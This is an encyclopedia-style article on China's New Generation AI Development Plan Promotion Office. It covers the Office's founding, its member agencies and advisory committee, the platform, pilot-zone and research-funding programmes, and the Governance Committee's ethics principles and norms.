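# China's New Generation AI Development Plan Promotion Office

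## How the Office was set up and who belongs to it

The New Generation AI Development Plan Promotion Office (新一代人工智能发展规划推进办公室, here "the Office") is an interministerial body inside China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Some English translations call it the Implementation Office. The government created it in 2017 to carry out the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan ("the Plan"), a national strategy that the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued that July. MOST leads the Office, about fifteen ministries and commissions take part, and a separate committee of 27 experts gives advice. The Office's job is to coordinate, because the Plan covers factories, hospitals, schools, courts and the armed forces, and no single ministry runs all of those.

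### Where the Plan came from

The Plan grew out of a proposal made in July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and a group of fellow academicians (members of China's national academies of science and engineering) urged the government to start a major AI research programme. Li Meng, a vice minister at MOST, gave this account at a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing on 21 July 2017, the day after the Plan came out. The central leadership quickly adopted the idea and expanded it to include both the research programme, which became the Major Project, and a plan for developing AI in China as a whole.

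MOST, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), drafted that plan under the direct leadership of Vice Premier Liu Yandong. The Academy had done the preparatory studies. According to Li, several hundred experts from the two academies, the research universities and AI companies took part. The Politburo Standing Committee, the innermost circle of the Communist Party leadership, and an executive meeting of the State Council then approved the draft. The process took about a year.

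Two of the three drafters were science bodies, which partly explains why a science ministry took charge of carrying out the Plan. The policy analyst Matt Sheehan judges in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) that MOST was probably the lead author and certainly the lead implementer. MOST had also run the 863 and 973 programmes, two long-standing state schemes for applied and basic research, both of which had funded work on technologies that underlie AI.

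At the briefing, a reporter asked what was "new" about new-generation AI. Li answered that the term meant systems that learn from large amounts of data, together with methods inspired by brain science, as opposed to the hand-coded knowledge of earlier decades. He said that "strong" AI, close to human intelligence, would need breakthroughs in brain science and that the general international expectation was for it to arrive around 2050. The officials who designed the Office were thus planning for useful technology and left human-level systems to a later generation.

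The goals come in three steps, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version of the Plan, renders as follows.

| Target year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced world level | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | First laws and regulations; capacity to assess and control AI security |
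| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB | More complete laws, ethical norms and policies |

By 2030 China is also to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", the phrase that drew most of the attention abroad. The Chinese adjective, 主要, can mean "major" as well as "primary", so the original is less clearly a claim to first place than the English translation. Li told the same briefing that China was not out to challenge any country. He said it was in the world's first tier but weak in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and senior talent.

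### The chain of command

The Plan's sixth and last chapter covers organisation. It places the National Science and Technology Structural Reform and Innovation System Construction Leading Small Group at the top. A leading small group is a committee of senior officials that settles questions no single ministry can settle alone. This one leads overall planning, deliberates on major tasks, policies and work arrangements, and has the power to "guide, coordinate and supervise relevant departments".

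An interministerial joint conference on the management of state science programmes sits below the group. It supports MOST, which runs the Major Project with other departments and links it to other research schemes. The conference is part of an earlier reform, set out in the State Council's 2014 plan to overhaul centrally funded research programmes, *关于深化中央财政科技计划（专项、基金等）管理改革的方案*. In that plan, the State Council complained that the programmes were duplicated, scattered, closed and inefficient, and that applicants sought money for projects through several channels at once. So in 2017 the government already had a forum for getting ministries to agree on research spending, but not one for AI policy in general.

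The chapter describes the Office in two sentences, saying that it "will be part of the Ministry of Science and Technology" and is "concretely responsible" for moving the Plan's implementation forward. It doesn't specify the Office's budget, staff numbers or members, or give it the power to issue instructions. The chapter then describes an advisory committee, which is to study long-range questions and give "advice and assessment" on major decisions about AI.

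Under the remaining provisions, officials are to break the Plan into tasks, name the unit responsible for each, set timetables and write annual and phased implementation plans. Annual assessments and a mid-term evaluation are to track progress, and the government is to adjust its programmes as the technology changes. The chapter does not name the body that carries out these assessments or require anyone to publish them.

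The Office's design follows a pattern that Japan's science and technology agency, JST, describes as common in Chinese science policy: a team of experts forms under the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, and MOST acts as its secretariat. China's science plan for 2006 to 2020 was developed in much this way. Working groups debated strategy for a year, and MOST edited the text. A secretariat can have real influence because it prepares the papers and manages the schedule. Formally, though, the leading small group makes the decisions and the Office carries them out.

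### The launch meeting of November 2017

MOST held a kick-off meeting for the Plan and the Major Project on 15 November 2017. Officials presented the Office at the meeting, and MOST named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as the first four companies to build shared AI platforms. The fullest short account in English is *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, by USITO, an association that represents American technology companies in Beijing.

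Wan Gang, the minister, and Wang Zhigang spoke for the ministry. Wan wanted AI deeply integrated with the "real economy", the part of the economy that makes goods and provides services. He also called for openness, more international cooperation and a market-oriented approach in which companies play the main role. Wang announced the Strategic Advisory Committee and said the meeting opened the implementation phase of the Plan. The ministry's leaders also mentioned risks to employment, ethics and privacy, and said government, industry and universities would have to deal with them together.

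USITO calls Wang deputy minister, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calls him minister-designate. He was a vice minister of the ministry and also secretary of its Party group. He already held both posts in July 2017, when the Xinhua reporters Chen, Yu and Hu interviewed him for *科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划*. The Party group takes the main decisions in a Chinese ministry, so its secretary can have as much influence as the minister. Wang, an engineer who had once run the state defence-electronics conglomerate CETC, replaced Wan as minister in March 2018 and stayed until October 2023. The Office therefore had the same senior official above it for its first six years.

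In the July interview, Wang had said that deployment was one part of the work and implementation the other nine. MOST's near-term jobs, he said, were starting the Major Project, running local trials, promoting open-source tools, and doing policy research and publicity. MOST could begin all four by itself. Wang did not mention the Office, although the Plan had announced it the day before.

### Which agencies sit in the Office

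Sources disagree about when the Office was founded. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay by two analysts of Chinese technology policy, dates it to September 2017, when, in their account, the State Council formalised roles and responsibilities for AI. CSET dates it to the November meeting. The dates could both be right, because New America's table of policy documents lists the November meeting as the occasion that made the Office public. The government most likely made the decision internally in September and announced it two months later.

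The number of members is also slightly uncertain. New America describes an office led by MOST "with 15 other agencies participating", which makes sixteen, while CSET counts representatives of fifteen ministries and commissions in all. USITO's statement that the Office "will engage with fifteen ministries and departments" fits either number. The difference probably depends on whether a translator counted MOST itself. CSET relied on Chinese government notices, which is a weak reason to prefer fifteen.

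All three English accounts give the number of member agencies, but none lists them. The NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) are very likely members, judging from their roles. The NDRC helped to draft the Plan, and MIIT is responsible for industrial policy.

New America reports that three organisations of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) belong to the Office, but does not name them. Their membership fits the Plan, which calls for two-way transfer of technology between civilian and military users and lists national defence among the fields where AI should spread. New America thinks the PLA mainly wanted to ensure that the armed forces quickly adopted private companies' inventions. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, not the State Council, so a civilian ministry has even less control over it than over other ministries.

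It is unclear whether the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, belonged to the Office. New America discusses the CAC at some length and expected it to concentrate on law, regulation and standards, with less influence over industry than MOST, the NDRC or MIIT. It names the CAC as one of four overseers of a separate industry alliance, but never as a member of the Office. This is only weak evidence that the CAC was not a member, since New America does not name the other civilian members either. If the CAC had no seat, the body in charge of the Plan lacked a regular channel to the agency that went on to write most of China's binding rules on AI.

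### The Strategic Advisory Committee

Much more is known about the advisers. CSET published profiles of all 27, and New America printed a table of their affiliations and fields.

| Group | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Pan Yunhe, Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| Other academicians | 16 | Cao Xuetao, Chen Chun, Gao Wen, Huang Ru, Li Bohu, Li Wei, Liu Ming, Lü Jian, Lü Yueguang, Mei Hong, Wang Tianran, Wu Cheng, Wu Manqing, Wu Zhiqiang, Xu Zongben, Zheng Nanning |
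| Researchers | 3 | Xu Bo, Li Bin, Zhao Chunjiang |
| Professors | 2 | Liu Zhong, Xue Lan |
| Company representatives | 5 | Min Wanli (Alibaba), Wang Haifeng (Baidu), Yao Xing (Tencent), Hu Yu (iFlytek), Yu Kai (Horizon Robotics) |

Academicians hold 17 of the 27 seats. Most of them work in computing, automation or electronics, and a few come from fields that apply AI, such as the immunologist Cao Xuetao and the city planner Wu Zhiqiang. Four of the five company members come from the firms that MOST picked for its first platforms, so those firms were advising the ministry on a programme they also stood to gain from. The fifth is from Horizon Robotics, which designs AI chips for vehicles.

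At least three committee members had military or defence ties. New America lists Lü Yueguang as a PLA specialist in civil-military integration, Liu Zhong as working at the National University of Defense Technology, and Wu Manqing as a specialist in defence electronics. Its table includes nobody who specialises in law or ethics. The closest is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who studies innovation and the globalisation of technology. The government evidently chose the committee to advise on research and industry, and when MOST wanted ethical principles two years later, it formed a different group, the Governance Committee.

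Wang Zhigang said the committee's task was to advise on "major deployments" in AI. Min Wanli of Alibaba told a Chinese business newspaper that same month that the job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, especially on the AI industry. It is hard to tell how much of this guidance the committee gave as a body. Apart from the launch, CSET found Chinese media reports of only one event that all the members attended, the Office's work conference on 15 February 2019. Two full gatherings in fifteen months are too few for close supervision of a national plan, but individual members may well have advised more often and less visibly, since senior academicians in China have many ways to reach officials.

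Some of them sat on several such bodies at once. SHEITC's *The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai* (2019), a notice from the city's commission for economy and information technology, lists Xu Kuangdi as head of Shanghai's own AI advisory committee and Pan Yunhe as a deputy head. Xu had led the 2016 proposal and Pan chaired the national committee, so both were also working together for a city government that was competing for AI investment. Such overlaps can spread ideas between levels of government without formal instruction, but they also make it difficult to credit a policy to one committee.

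### Coordination from a small ministry

The Plan has six main areas: a research and innovation system, a "smart" economy, a "smart" society, national security, infrastructure, and the Major Project. MOST had direct control over perhaps two of these, the first and the last. For the other four, the Office depended on agencies with their own budgets, superiors and firms to look after. Chinese ministries are equal in rank and cannot give one another orders, even through an interministerial office housed in one of them.

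New America describes MOST as a relatively small ministry with few subordinate industry bodies or state-owned enterprises. The NDRC could subsidize AI companies quickly and at its own discretion, and it had a say in foreign investment. With the Ministry of Finance, it also set overall investment levels in high technology. MOST's advantage was its control of most of the central government's research funding. This suggests that the Office had the most influence over agencies that wanted research money, and the least over those that could pay for their own projects or make their own rules.

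The Office was left with the ordinary work of a secretariat. It could call meetings, collect progress reports, propose who should do what and pass disputes up to the leading small group. According to New America, it would also lead the government's dealings with the large private companies, which were already building most of the AI in use. The Plan's chapter on organisation does not mention this duty. Much would also depend on political backing from above. Liu Yandong, who had directed the drafting, first oversaw the Plan's execution. New America points out that she and her expected successor had little background in technology, and that she relied on the science agencies for the detail. Its essay leaves open how far the effort would get and notes that earlier whole-of-government campaigns, for the internet of things in 2008 and big data in 2013, had faded away.

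Other ministries acted quickly. The NDRC published requirements for its own large AI projects in October 2017 and set up an industry alliance of more than 200 companies that autumn. In December MIIT issued a three-year action plan for the AI industry. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents it as one of several documents that added detail to the State Council's Plan. The Ministry of Education followed in April 2018 with a programme for universities, available in English as CSET's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*.

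The Office may have coordinated this burst of activity, perhaps by having each ministry write the plan for its own sector. But these ministries all answer to the State Council, and they had reason enough to respond to a State Council plan that the Politburo Standing Committee had approved, whether or not an office in MOST asked them to. The NDRC's alliance also brought together MOST, MIIT and the CAC, which suggests that the NDRC did not regard the Office as the only place to coordinate AI policy.

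MOST's own officials also blurred the line between the ministry and the Office. When Li Meng reviewed progress at a Beijing conference in October 2019, he described the ministry as the body speeding up the Plan's implementation (Huanqiu, *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿*, 2019). This may be only a figure of speech, since the Office is part of the ministry, but it does mean that an achievement announced by MOST cannot simply be credited to the fifteen agencies together.

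These possibilities would be easier to tell apart with minutes in which the Office gave a task to another ministry, a budget that changed at its request, or one of the annual assessments that the Plan called for. The founding documents include none of these. They show that the Office had a mandate to move the Plan forward, but not whether the other ministries did anything because of it.

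## The programmes: companies, cities and research money

In its first years, the Plan produced results mainly through three programmes: titles for companies, titles for cities, and research grants. MOST wrote the rules for all three, chose the winners and signed the notices. The Office's clearest written role is in the programme for cities, where MOST committed to using the Office to coordinate with other ministries.

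### Open innovation platforms

For each open innovation platform, MOST names one company in a field of AI to build tools, such as datasets, models and programming interfaces, for everyone else to use. The first four companies quickly became known as the "national team", a phrase used in the South China Morning Post's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*. MOST added the face-recognition company SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies at a Shanghai conference in August 2019. EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* (2019) lists the ten.

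| Named in | Companies and fields |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Baidu (autonomous driving), Alibaba (city management), Tencent (medical imaging), iFlytek (speech) |
| 2018 | SenseTime (intelligent vision) |
| 2019 | Yitu (visual computing), Mininglamp (marketing), Huawei (basic software and hardware), Ping An (inclusive finance), Hikvision (video sensing), JD.com (supply chains), Megvii (image sensing), Qihoo 360 (cybersecurity), TAL (education), Xiaomi (smart homes) |

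MOST published rules for the programme only in August 2019, in its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019). In principle each field gets one platform, but SenseTime, Yitu, Hikvision and Megvii all work on computer vision, so MOST split that market four ways, which spared it from picking a single champion.

The title comes with no fixed grant. The company is the main funder and must commit money, staff and infrastructure for the long term. It must offer open services that outsiders can review, help small firms develop and test products, and follow the Governance Committee's 2019 principles. It may charge for some of its technology. Each year it reports to the provincial science department, which checks the report and passes it to MOST. MOST will close a platform if the company can no longer do the job or if the platform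 has "a negative effect on society". The second ground is vague enough to cover a great deal, but the text does not go as far as CSET's introduction to the translation, which describes a right to close any platform at any time for any reason.

MOST ran this programme alone. The guidance mentions neither the Office nor the Strategic Advisory Committee. Reviewers come from the Major Project's expert group, from the people who draft its calls, and from the managers of existing platforms. Companies already on the national team could therefore help decide who joined them.

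Companies mostly gained the government's endorsement. Raymond Wang, a consultant at Roland Berger, told the South China Morning Post that the endorsement could help Baidu work with carmakers and give Tencent wider access to hospital data. He also worried that it would make life harder for latecomers.

The companies were already in these businesses before the programme began. Baidu had opened its Apollo driving software to outside developers earlier in 2017 and wanted autonomous cars on Chinese roads by the end of 2018. iFlytek dominated voice recognition, and Tencent had more than 50 AI researchers in mainland China. The selection rules make this almost unavoidable, because applicants must already have "outstanding technological strength". The success of a platform company's products is therefore poor evidence that the programme worked. MOST could more plausibly have changed how much the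 companies shared, for instance by getting them to release datasets that they would otherwise have kept. The annual reports might settle this, but the guidance does not require anyone to publish them.

The list of companies seems to have stopped at fifteen, the number that researchers at Nankai University still used in 2022. In 2023 MOST approved a different kind of platform, for public computing power, with nine approved outright and sixteen in preparation, including one at the national supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou. Provinces also used the name for their own platforms. Guangxi's 2025 rules apply it to research institutes, joint innovation centres and laboratories shared with partners in Southeast Asia, a very different model from one company serving one field.

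### Pilot zones

A pilot zone is a city or county that MOST approves to test AI applications and policies. Beijing became the first in February 2019, and MOST issued the rules for the zones that August in *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019).

To qualify, a city needed universities or institutes with AI programmes, strong research teams, good data and computing facilities and, in principle, a national high-tech or innovation zone. Its core AI industry had to exceed 5 billion yuan and its related industries 20 billion yuan. It also needed an AI plan, a special AI fund and a body to promote the technology. Cities that already hosted an open innovation platform had priority, and a few counties with a strong AI industry could also apply.

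A successful city took on four tasks. It had to demonstrate AI in areas such as manufacturing, medicine and transport, and to build networks, data centres and computing capacity. It also had to try out policies in areas such as data, intellectual property, tax and social security. The most unusual task was to run "social experiments", long-term studies of how AI affects people's behaviour, employment and incomes. If cities had run these studies and published the data, China would have had evidence about AI's social effects that few governments have.

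Cities applied through their provinces. MOST then convened a panel drawn mainly from the Strategic Advisory Committee and the Governance Committee, made the decision itself and received an annual report from each zone. Local governments were to provide most of the money. The Office appears at the end of the 2019 guidelines, where MOST promises to give "full play to the coordinating role" of the Office and to work with other departments on planning and policy guidance. Involving other departments made sense because a science ministry cannot change tax or social security rules for a city. But the guidelines do not identify any rule that another ministry would relax, or give the Office a vote on which cities qualified.

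MOST replaced the guidelines after thirteen months with a revised version in 2020. The ministry kept the target of about 20 zones by 2023 but put more weight on solving major problems in AI research and commercialisation, and on bringing science, industry and finance together.

The first six cities were Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020) lists eleven zones by March 2020, after the addition of Deqing County, Chengdu, Chongqing, Jinan and Xi'an. Li Meng put the number at 17 in December 2021, according to China Daily (2021), and the final total appears to be 18. MOST came close to its target about two years early and then added almost no more zones.

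MIIT also ran its own zones, called pilot zones for the innovation and application of AI. Xinhua counted eight in February 2021, in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Jinan-Qingdao, Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu. All of these cities except Qingdao, which shares a zone with Jinan, also had a MOST zone. This overlap is some of the best available evidence of how well the Office coordinated. Two ministries that were supposed to be working on one plan gave nearly the same title to nearly the same cities, each through its own procedure. They may have divided the work sensibly, with MOST handling research and policy trials and MIIT handling industry, but the Office did not bring about a single programme.

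### Provincial and city plans

Local governments followed the Plan with plans of their own, partly because MOST required a city to have a published AI plan and a budget before it could get a pilot zone. 斯百德产业政策研究院 (2022), an industrial policy research institute, compiled these local policies by city. Shenzhen, for example, has an action plan for 2019 to 2023, while Tianjin and Hangzhou adopted measures specifically for their pilot zones.

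*Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), a study of China's AI sector, describes local governments competing for talent, with second-tier cities especially active in offering new policies. It presents the whole approach as trial and error, in which officials test a measure locally, then drop it, refine it or extend it nationwide.

Guangdong set up its own version of the Major Project. In its 2019 "New Generation AI" call, the province offered research grants, usually for three years, on condition that the results be used in Guangdong. A national plan could thus produce local programmes that partly worked against a national market. Guangdong was still issuing AI policy in 2024, when it published *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries*. By then the province cited the Party's and State Council's general decisions on AI, and its economic aim was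 "new productive forces", a slogan that came after the Plan.

### The Major Project

The Plan calls its research design "1+N". The "1" is the Major Project, which pays for basic theory and for technologies that many industries share. The "N" is the other national programmes that involve AI, in fields such as brain science, quantum computing and robotics. The design let the government call AI a single national effort while these programmes kept their own budgets.

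MOST issued the annual calls, and teams of universities, institutes and companies applied. Under MOST's notice for the 2021 call, applicants first sent an outline of about 3,000 characters and then a full proposal. Thirty-three projects started in 2019, according to Li Meng in Xinhua's *China promotes local AI pilot zones* (2020).

In its 2020 call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, MOST set aside 560 million yuan of state funds for 22 tasks: five in basic theory, eleven in shared technologies, one in chips and five in applications such as factory scheduling and cancer imaging. For most tasks, MOST would fund one project. If the two leading bids scored about the same but took clearly different technical routes, it would fund both for a first phase, compare the results and then decide how to continue. A project could include up to ten institutions and last three to five years.

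Projects had to match state money with other funds, usually from companies or local governments, except in basic theory. The minimum was two yuan for each yuan from the state for shared technologies and applications, and one for chips. In the 2021 call, which offered 534 million yuan for 21 tasks, MOST asked for four yuan for each state yuan on two farming tasks: a knowledge service for farmers and a system for diagnosing livestock disease. For a project that receives 20 million yuan from the state, the minimum matching funds are as follows.

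| Type of project | Minimum ratio | Other funds (million yuan) | Total (million yuan) | State share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | None | 0 | 20 | Up to all |
| Chips (2020) | 1:1 | 20 | 40 | Half |
| Shared technologies, applications | 2:1 | 40 | 60 | A third |
| Two farming tasks (2021) | 4:1 | 80 | 100 | A fifth |

Matching lets a small budget support more research. If all 560 million yuan in the 2020 call had gone to projects matched at two to one, it would have supported at least 1.68 billion yuan of research, including the grants themselves. The true minimum is lower, because some of the money went to chips and theory. Matching also favours work that someone already wants to pay for. A company willing to put 40 million yuan into a project might well have done some of it without the grant, and unless the auditors are strict, it can count staff and equipment it was going to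 pay for anyway towards its share.

The sums were small compared with private spending. At the exchange rate of the time, 560 million yuan was about 80 million dollars. In 2017 Alibaba had announced 15 billion dollars for research over three years, though not all of that was for AI. The Major Project's funding could matter to a university laboratory, but it was too small to determine what the large companies built.

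The tasks give a fair idea of what MOST and its experts expected from AI in 2020. Two of the five theory tasks and the only chip task were modelled on the brain, in keeping with Li Meng's emphasis on brain science in 2017. One theory task covered general language models, which became the most important line of AI research, but its projects were small, with at most two institutions each.

Another task, on security, required teams to develop formal verification (mathematical proof that a system stays within set limits) for at least three common types of deep-learning model with a million parameters or more. They also had to build a platform for testing attacks and defences. The Major Project was therefore paying for technical work on AI safety by 2020, though this was one of 22 tasks and was aimed at malicious inputs and unreliable software.

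A programme with almost the same name, the New Generation AI National Science and Technology Major Project, is now making grants. In November 2026 its project office, which is not the Promotion Office, invited applications for 2027. The project office screens the applications and organises the expert review itself. One project, led by Tianjin University, will build AI agents for materials science. Tianjin Daily reported in November that the project has a budget of 100 million yuan, including 20 million from the central government. The central government's share was also one-fifth in the farming tasks of 2021.

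### Smaller programmes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, opened in November 2018 as part of a city action plan. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) describes the plan as "under the guidance of" MOST and the Beijing government. BAAI was essentially a city project with MOST's approval. Its director, Huang Tiejun, told the conference that Huanqiu covered in 2019 that BAAI had chosen 69 scientists to support and set up joint laboratories with Megvii and JD.com within a year. Its best-known result, from June 2021, is WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. BAAI could support individual researchers over several years, which probably suited this kind of work better than the Major Project's task lists did.

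In July 2022 MOST, the ministries for education, industry, transport and agriculture, and the National Health Commission issued *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation to Promote the High-Quality Development*. With six signatories, this was the most clearly interministerial of the programmes. A "scenario" is a real setting, such as a port or a hospital, that its owner opens to companies so that they can develop AI there. The aim was to move from "providing policies" and "providing projects" to "providing opportunities". The opinions also gave MOST's and MIIT's zones the same job. The Office existed to arrange this kind of agreement, but its name is not on the document.

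In August MOST followed up alone with ten demonstration scenarios: farms, ports, mines, factories, homes, education, autonomous driving, medical diagnosis, courts and supply chains. Xinhua reported that the ministry would choose sites mainly in its pilot zones and build on state-funded research and the platform companies. The reward for meeting the standard was publicity. These scenarios are the latest known result of this policy.

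The opinions had also encouraged scientists to use AI in drug development, genetics, crop breeding and new materials. In 2023 MOST and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main funder of basic research, turned this into a programme called "AI for Science" in much the same fields. These two bodies ran it, not the Office. The programme's own results are hard to trace, but the Tianjin University project shows the government was still funding AI in materials science in late 2026.

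### The development reports

The *China New Generation AI Development Report* series is MOST's survey of national progress. The ministry's policy institute, the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, led the writing, with a MOST research centre and other institutions, so the reports describe a policy from the point of view of the people responsible for it.

Nankai University's series has almost the same title but adds "technology industry". The economist Liu Gang is the lead author of the 2022 edition, *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告*, which the Tianjin science bureau and the Chinese Academy of Engineering helped to fund. The Academy had helped to draft the Plan, so this source isn't fully independent either. Liu and colleagues used a different method, starting from 2,200 AI companies and mapping their technical partnerships, investors and key staff.

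They found the fifteen platform companies among the best-connected points in this network and concluded that such companies lead the industry. That may be true, but MOST had picked the fifteen because they were already leaders. The results for the "real economy", which the Plan was meant to transform, were less flattering. In 2021 about 77 percent of the AI companies' partnerships across the three main sectors were in services, 23 percent in industry and construction, and only 0.4 percent in farming.

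### Tests of the programmes' effects

Economists have tried to measure the zones' effects by comparing changes in zone cities with changes elsewhere over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups would have developed in parallel without the zones. *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* links the 18 MOST zones to a lower risk of sudden falls in local companies' share prices. *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* finds that young people started more businesses in AI pilot cities.

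MOST did not choose cities at random. *Can artificial intelligence applications improve food supply capacity?* treats approval as an "exogenous policy shock", an event unrelated to the cities' own prospects, but approval depended on a large AI industry, good universities and a willing local government. Cities with these advantages were likely to pull ahead anyway. To address this problem, the entrepreneurship study repeats its test using only provinces that contain a pilot city. The effect remains, which helps a little, but Hangzhou is still very different from most other cities in Zhejiang.

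The two sets of zones cause further confusion. *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* tests MIIT's zones, but eight of its nine treated cities also had a MOST zone, so it can't separate the effects of the two policies. *Artificial intelligence technology application and corporate ESG performance* also studies MIIT's zones but describes their purpose in terms very close to MOST's 2020 guidelines. The share-price study dates all 18 MOST zones to 2019 and 2020, although the last five came later. If its calculations use those dates, it counts some cities as zones before they became zones.

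A better test would compare the zones with cities that applied and narrowly failed, and the platform companies with similar firms that MOST turned down. Nobody appears to have made either comparison, so the 18 zones, 15 platforms and yearly research budgets show how active MOST was, but not how much of the same investment and research would have gone ahead without it.

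## The ethics principles and review rules

MOST's work under the Plan covered ethics as well as money and titles. In 2019 the Office, acting in its own name, set up the Governance Committee, a small group of experts who wrote two sets of national guidelines for AI, neither of which carried penalties. Starting in 2022, the government added ethics review, which some AI research must now pass before it starts.

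### The Plan's provisions on law and safety

The Plan's fifth chapter begins with law and ethics. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council calls for research into civil and criminal responsibility for harm involving AI, a "traceability and accountability system", a code of conduct for AI product designers, and ways to handle emergencies. Autonomous driving and service robots were to get safety rules first because they were fairly close to everyday use.

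Later, the same chapter describes how officials were to supervise AI. They were to watch for early signs of danger, develop test methods, build a shared test platform, certify products, punish the abuse of data, and supervise both the design and the use of algorithms. The aim was to keep AI "secure and controllable" (安全可控), a phrase the chapter does not define. 安全 can mean safety or security, and in other Chinese technology policies the whole phrase often means that a system does not depend on foreign suppliers.

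The State Council wanted officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It also listed "robot alienation" as a problem for international study. The term may refer to machines that turn against people, but the chapter doesn't explain it.

Parts of this programme became binding. Institutions must put risky AI research through ethics review, and companies must assess the safety of their generative AI services, under rules led mostly by the CAC (Ng 2024, *AI Policy in China*). Ethics reviewers now check traceability. The ethics texts leave the question of who is liable when an AI system injures somebody to general law.

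### The Governance Committee

According to the introduction to the Chinese text of the 2019 principles, the Office set up the Governance Committee to promote the healthy development of AI, support research on its legal, ethical and social problems, and advance global governance. DigiChina says that MOST set it up. The date is also uncertain. DigiChina gives March 2019, while *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) gives February. Officials may have decided to create the committee at the Office's February work conference and announced it the next month.

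The chair was Xue Lan, who also sat on the Strategic Advisory Committee. DigiChina lists six other members:

- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com
- Yin Qi, Megvii

Nobody came from a court, a trade union or a consumer group. People from JD.com and Megvii helped write the principles, which both companies had to follow after they became platform companies in August 2019.

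The committee collected suggestions online and consulted other experts. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. Other groups were writing principles at the same time. BAAI, which Huang directed, published its own on 28 May, and an industry alliance released a draft pledge three days later.

In October 2023 two members, Xue and Gao, joined 22 other researchers in writing "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", an article on extreme risks which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, points out in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* that both belonged to the Governance Committee. However, they signed as individuals, four years after the committee published its principles.

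### The eight principles of June 2019

The committee published its *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* on 17 June 2019.

| Principle | Main content |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values; nobody should abuse it |
| Fairness and justice | Developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products |
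| Inclusivity and sharing | AI should save resources, narrow regional gaps and help disadvantaged groups, without data monopolies |
| Respect for privacy | People should know how others use their data and be able to withdraw permission |
| Safety and controllability | Systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and resistant to interference |
| Shared responsibility | Developers and users should be accountable and tell people about risks |
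| Open collaboration | Countries should work towards common standards while respecting each other's approaches |
| Agile governance | Authorities should deal with risks as they appear and study those of more advanced AI |

On safety, the committee wanted systems to "gradually achieve auditability, supervisability, traceability, and trustworthiness". It set no deadline and gave auditors no test for failing a system. The last principle, which comes closest to long-term AI safety, calls for continued research into the risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a way that is good for humanity. DigiChina translates this as "beneficial to society", but the Chinese word, 人类, means humankind.

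DigiChina translates 人类权益 in the first principle as "human rights", but the Chinese phrase means the "rights and interests" of human beings. The committee did use 人权, the ordinary Chinese term for human rights, in its 2021 norms.

Most of the principles would have been familiar abroad. Zeng Yi told Liu that they differed in calling for harmony between people and ecology, whereas many companies put humans at the centre. He also expected the pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai to show more concrete ways of applying the principles.

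The committee attached no penalty to the principles and named no supervisor. A platform company that ignored them might have lost its title under MOST's rules, but other companies did not face that risk. A year later, in an interview published as *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020), Xue said that more companies had issued internal policies based on the principles. He also said that companies should collect less user data and protect it better. The interview is modest evidence that firms responded, since Xue was judging his own committee's work and the article does not include the number of companies. It provides no evidence that firms changed their products.

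### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

The committee's second text, the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, is much more specific. The committee released it on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. In an interview about the release, Xue said that small problems, if ignored, can build up until society rejects a technology altogether. He wanted the norms to guide government departments as well as companies.

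The norms consist of six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, divided among people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. The requirement on control gives people the right to refuse an AI service and, at any time, to leave an interaction or halt a system. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives the committee's summary as "Ensure that AI is always under human control." The committee also insisted that humans bear final responsibility, so a company cannot blame its algorithm.

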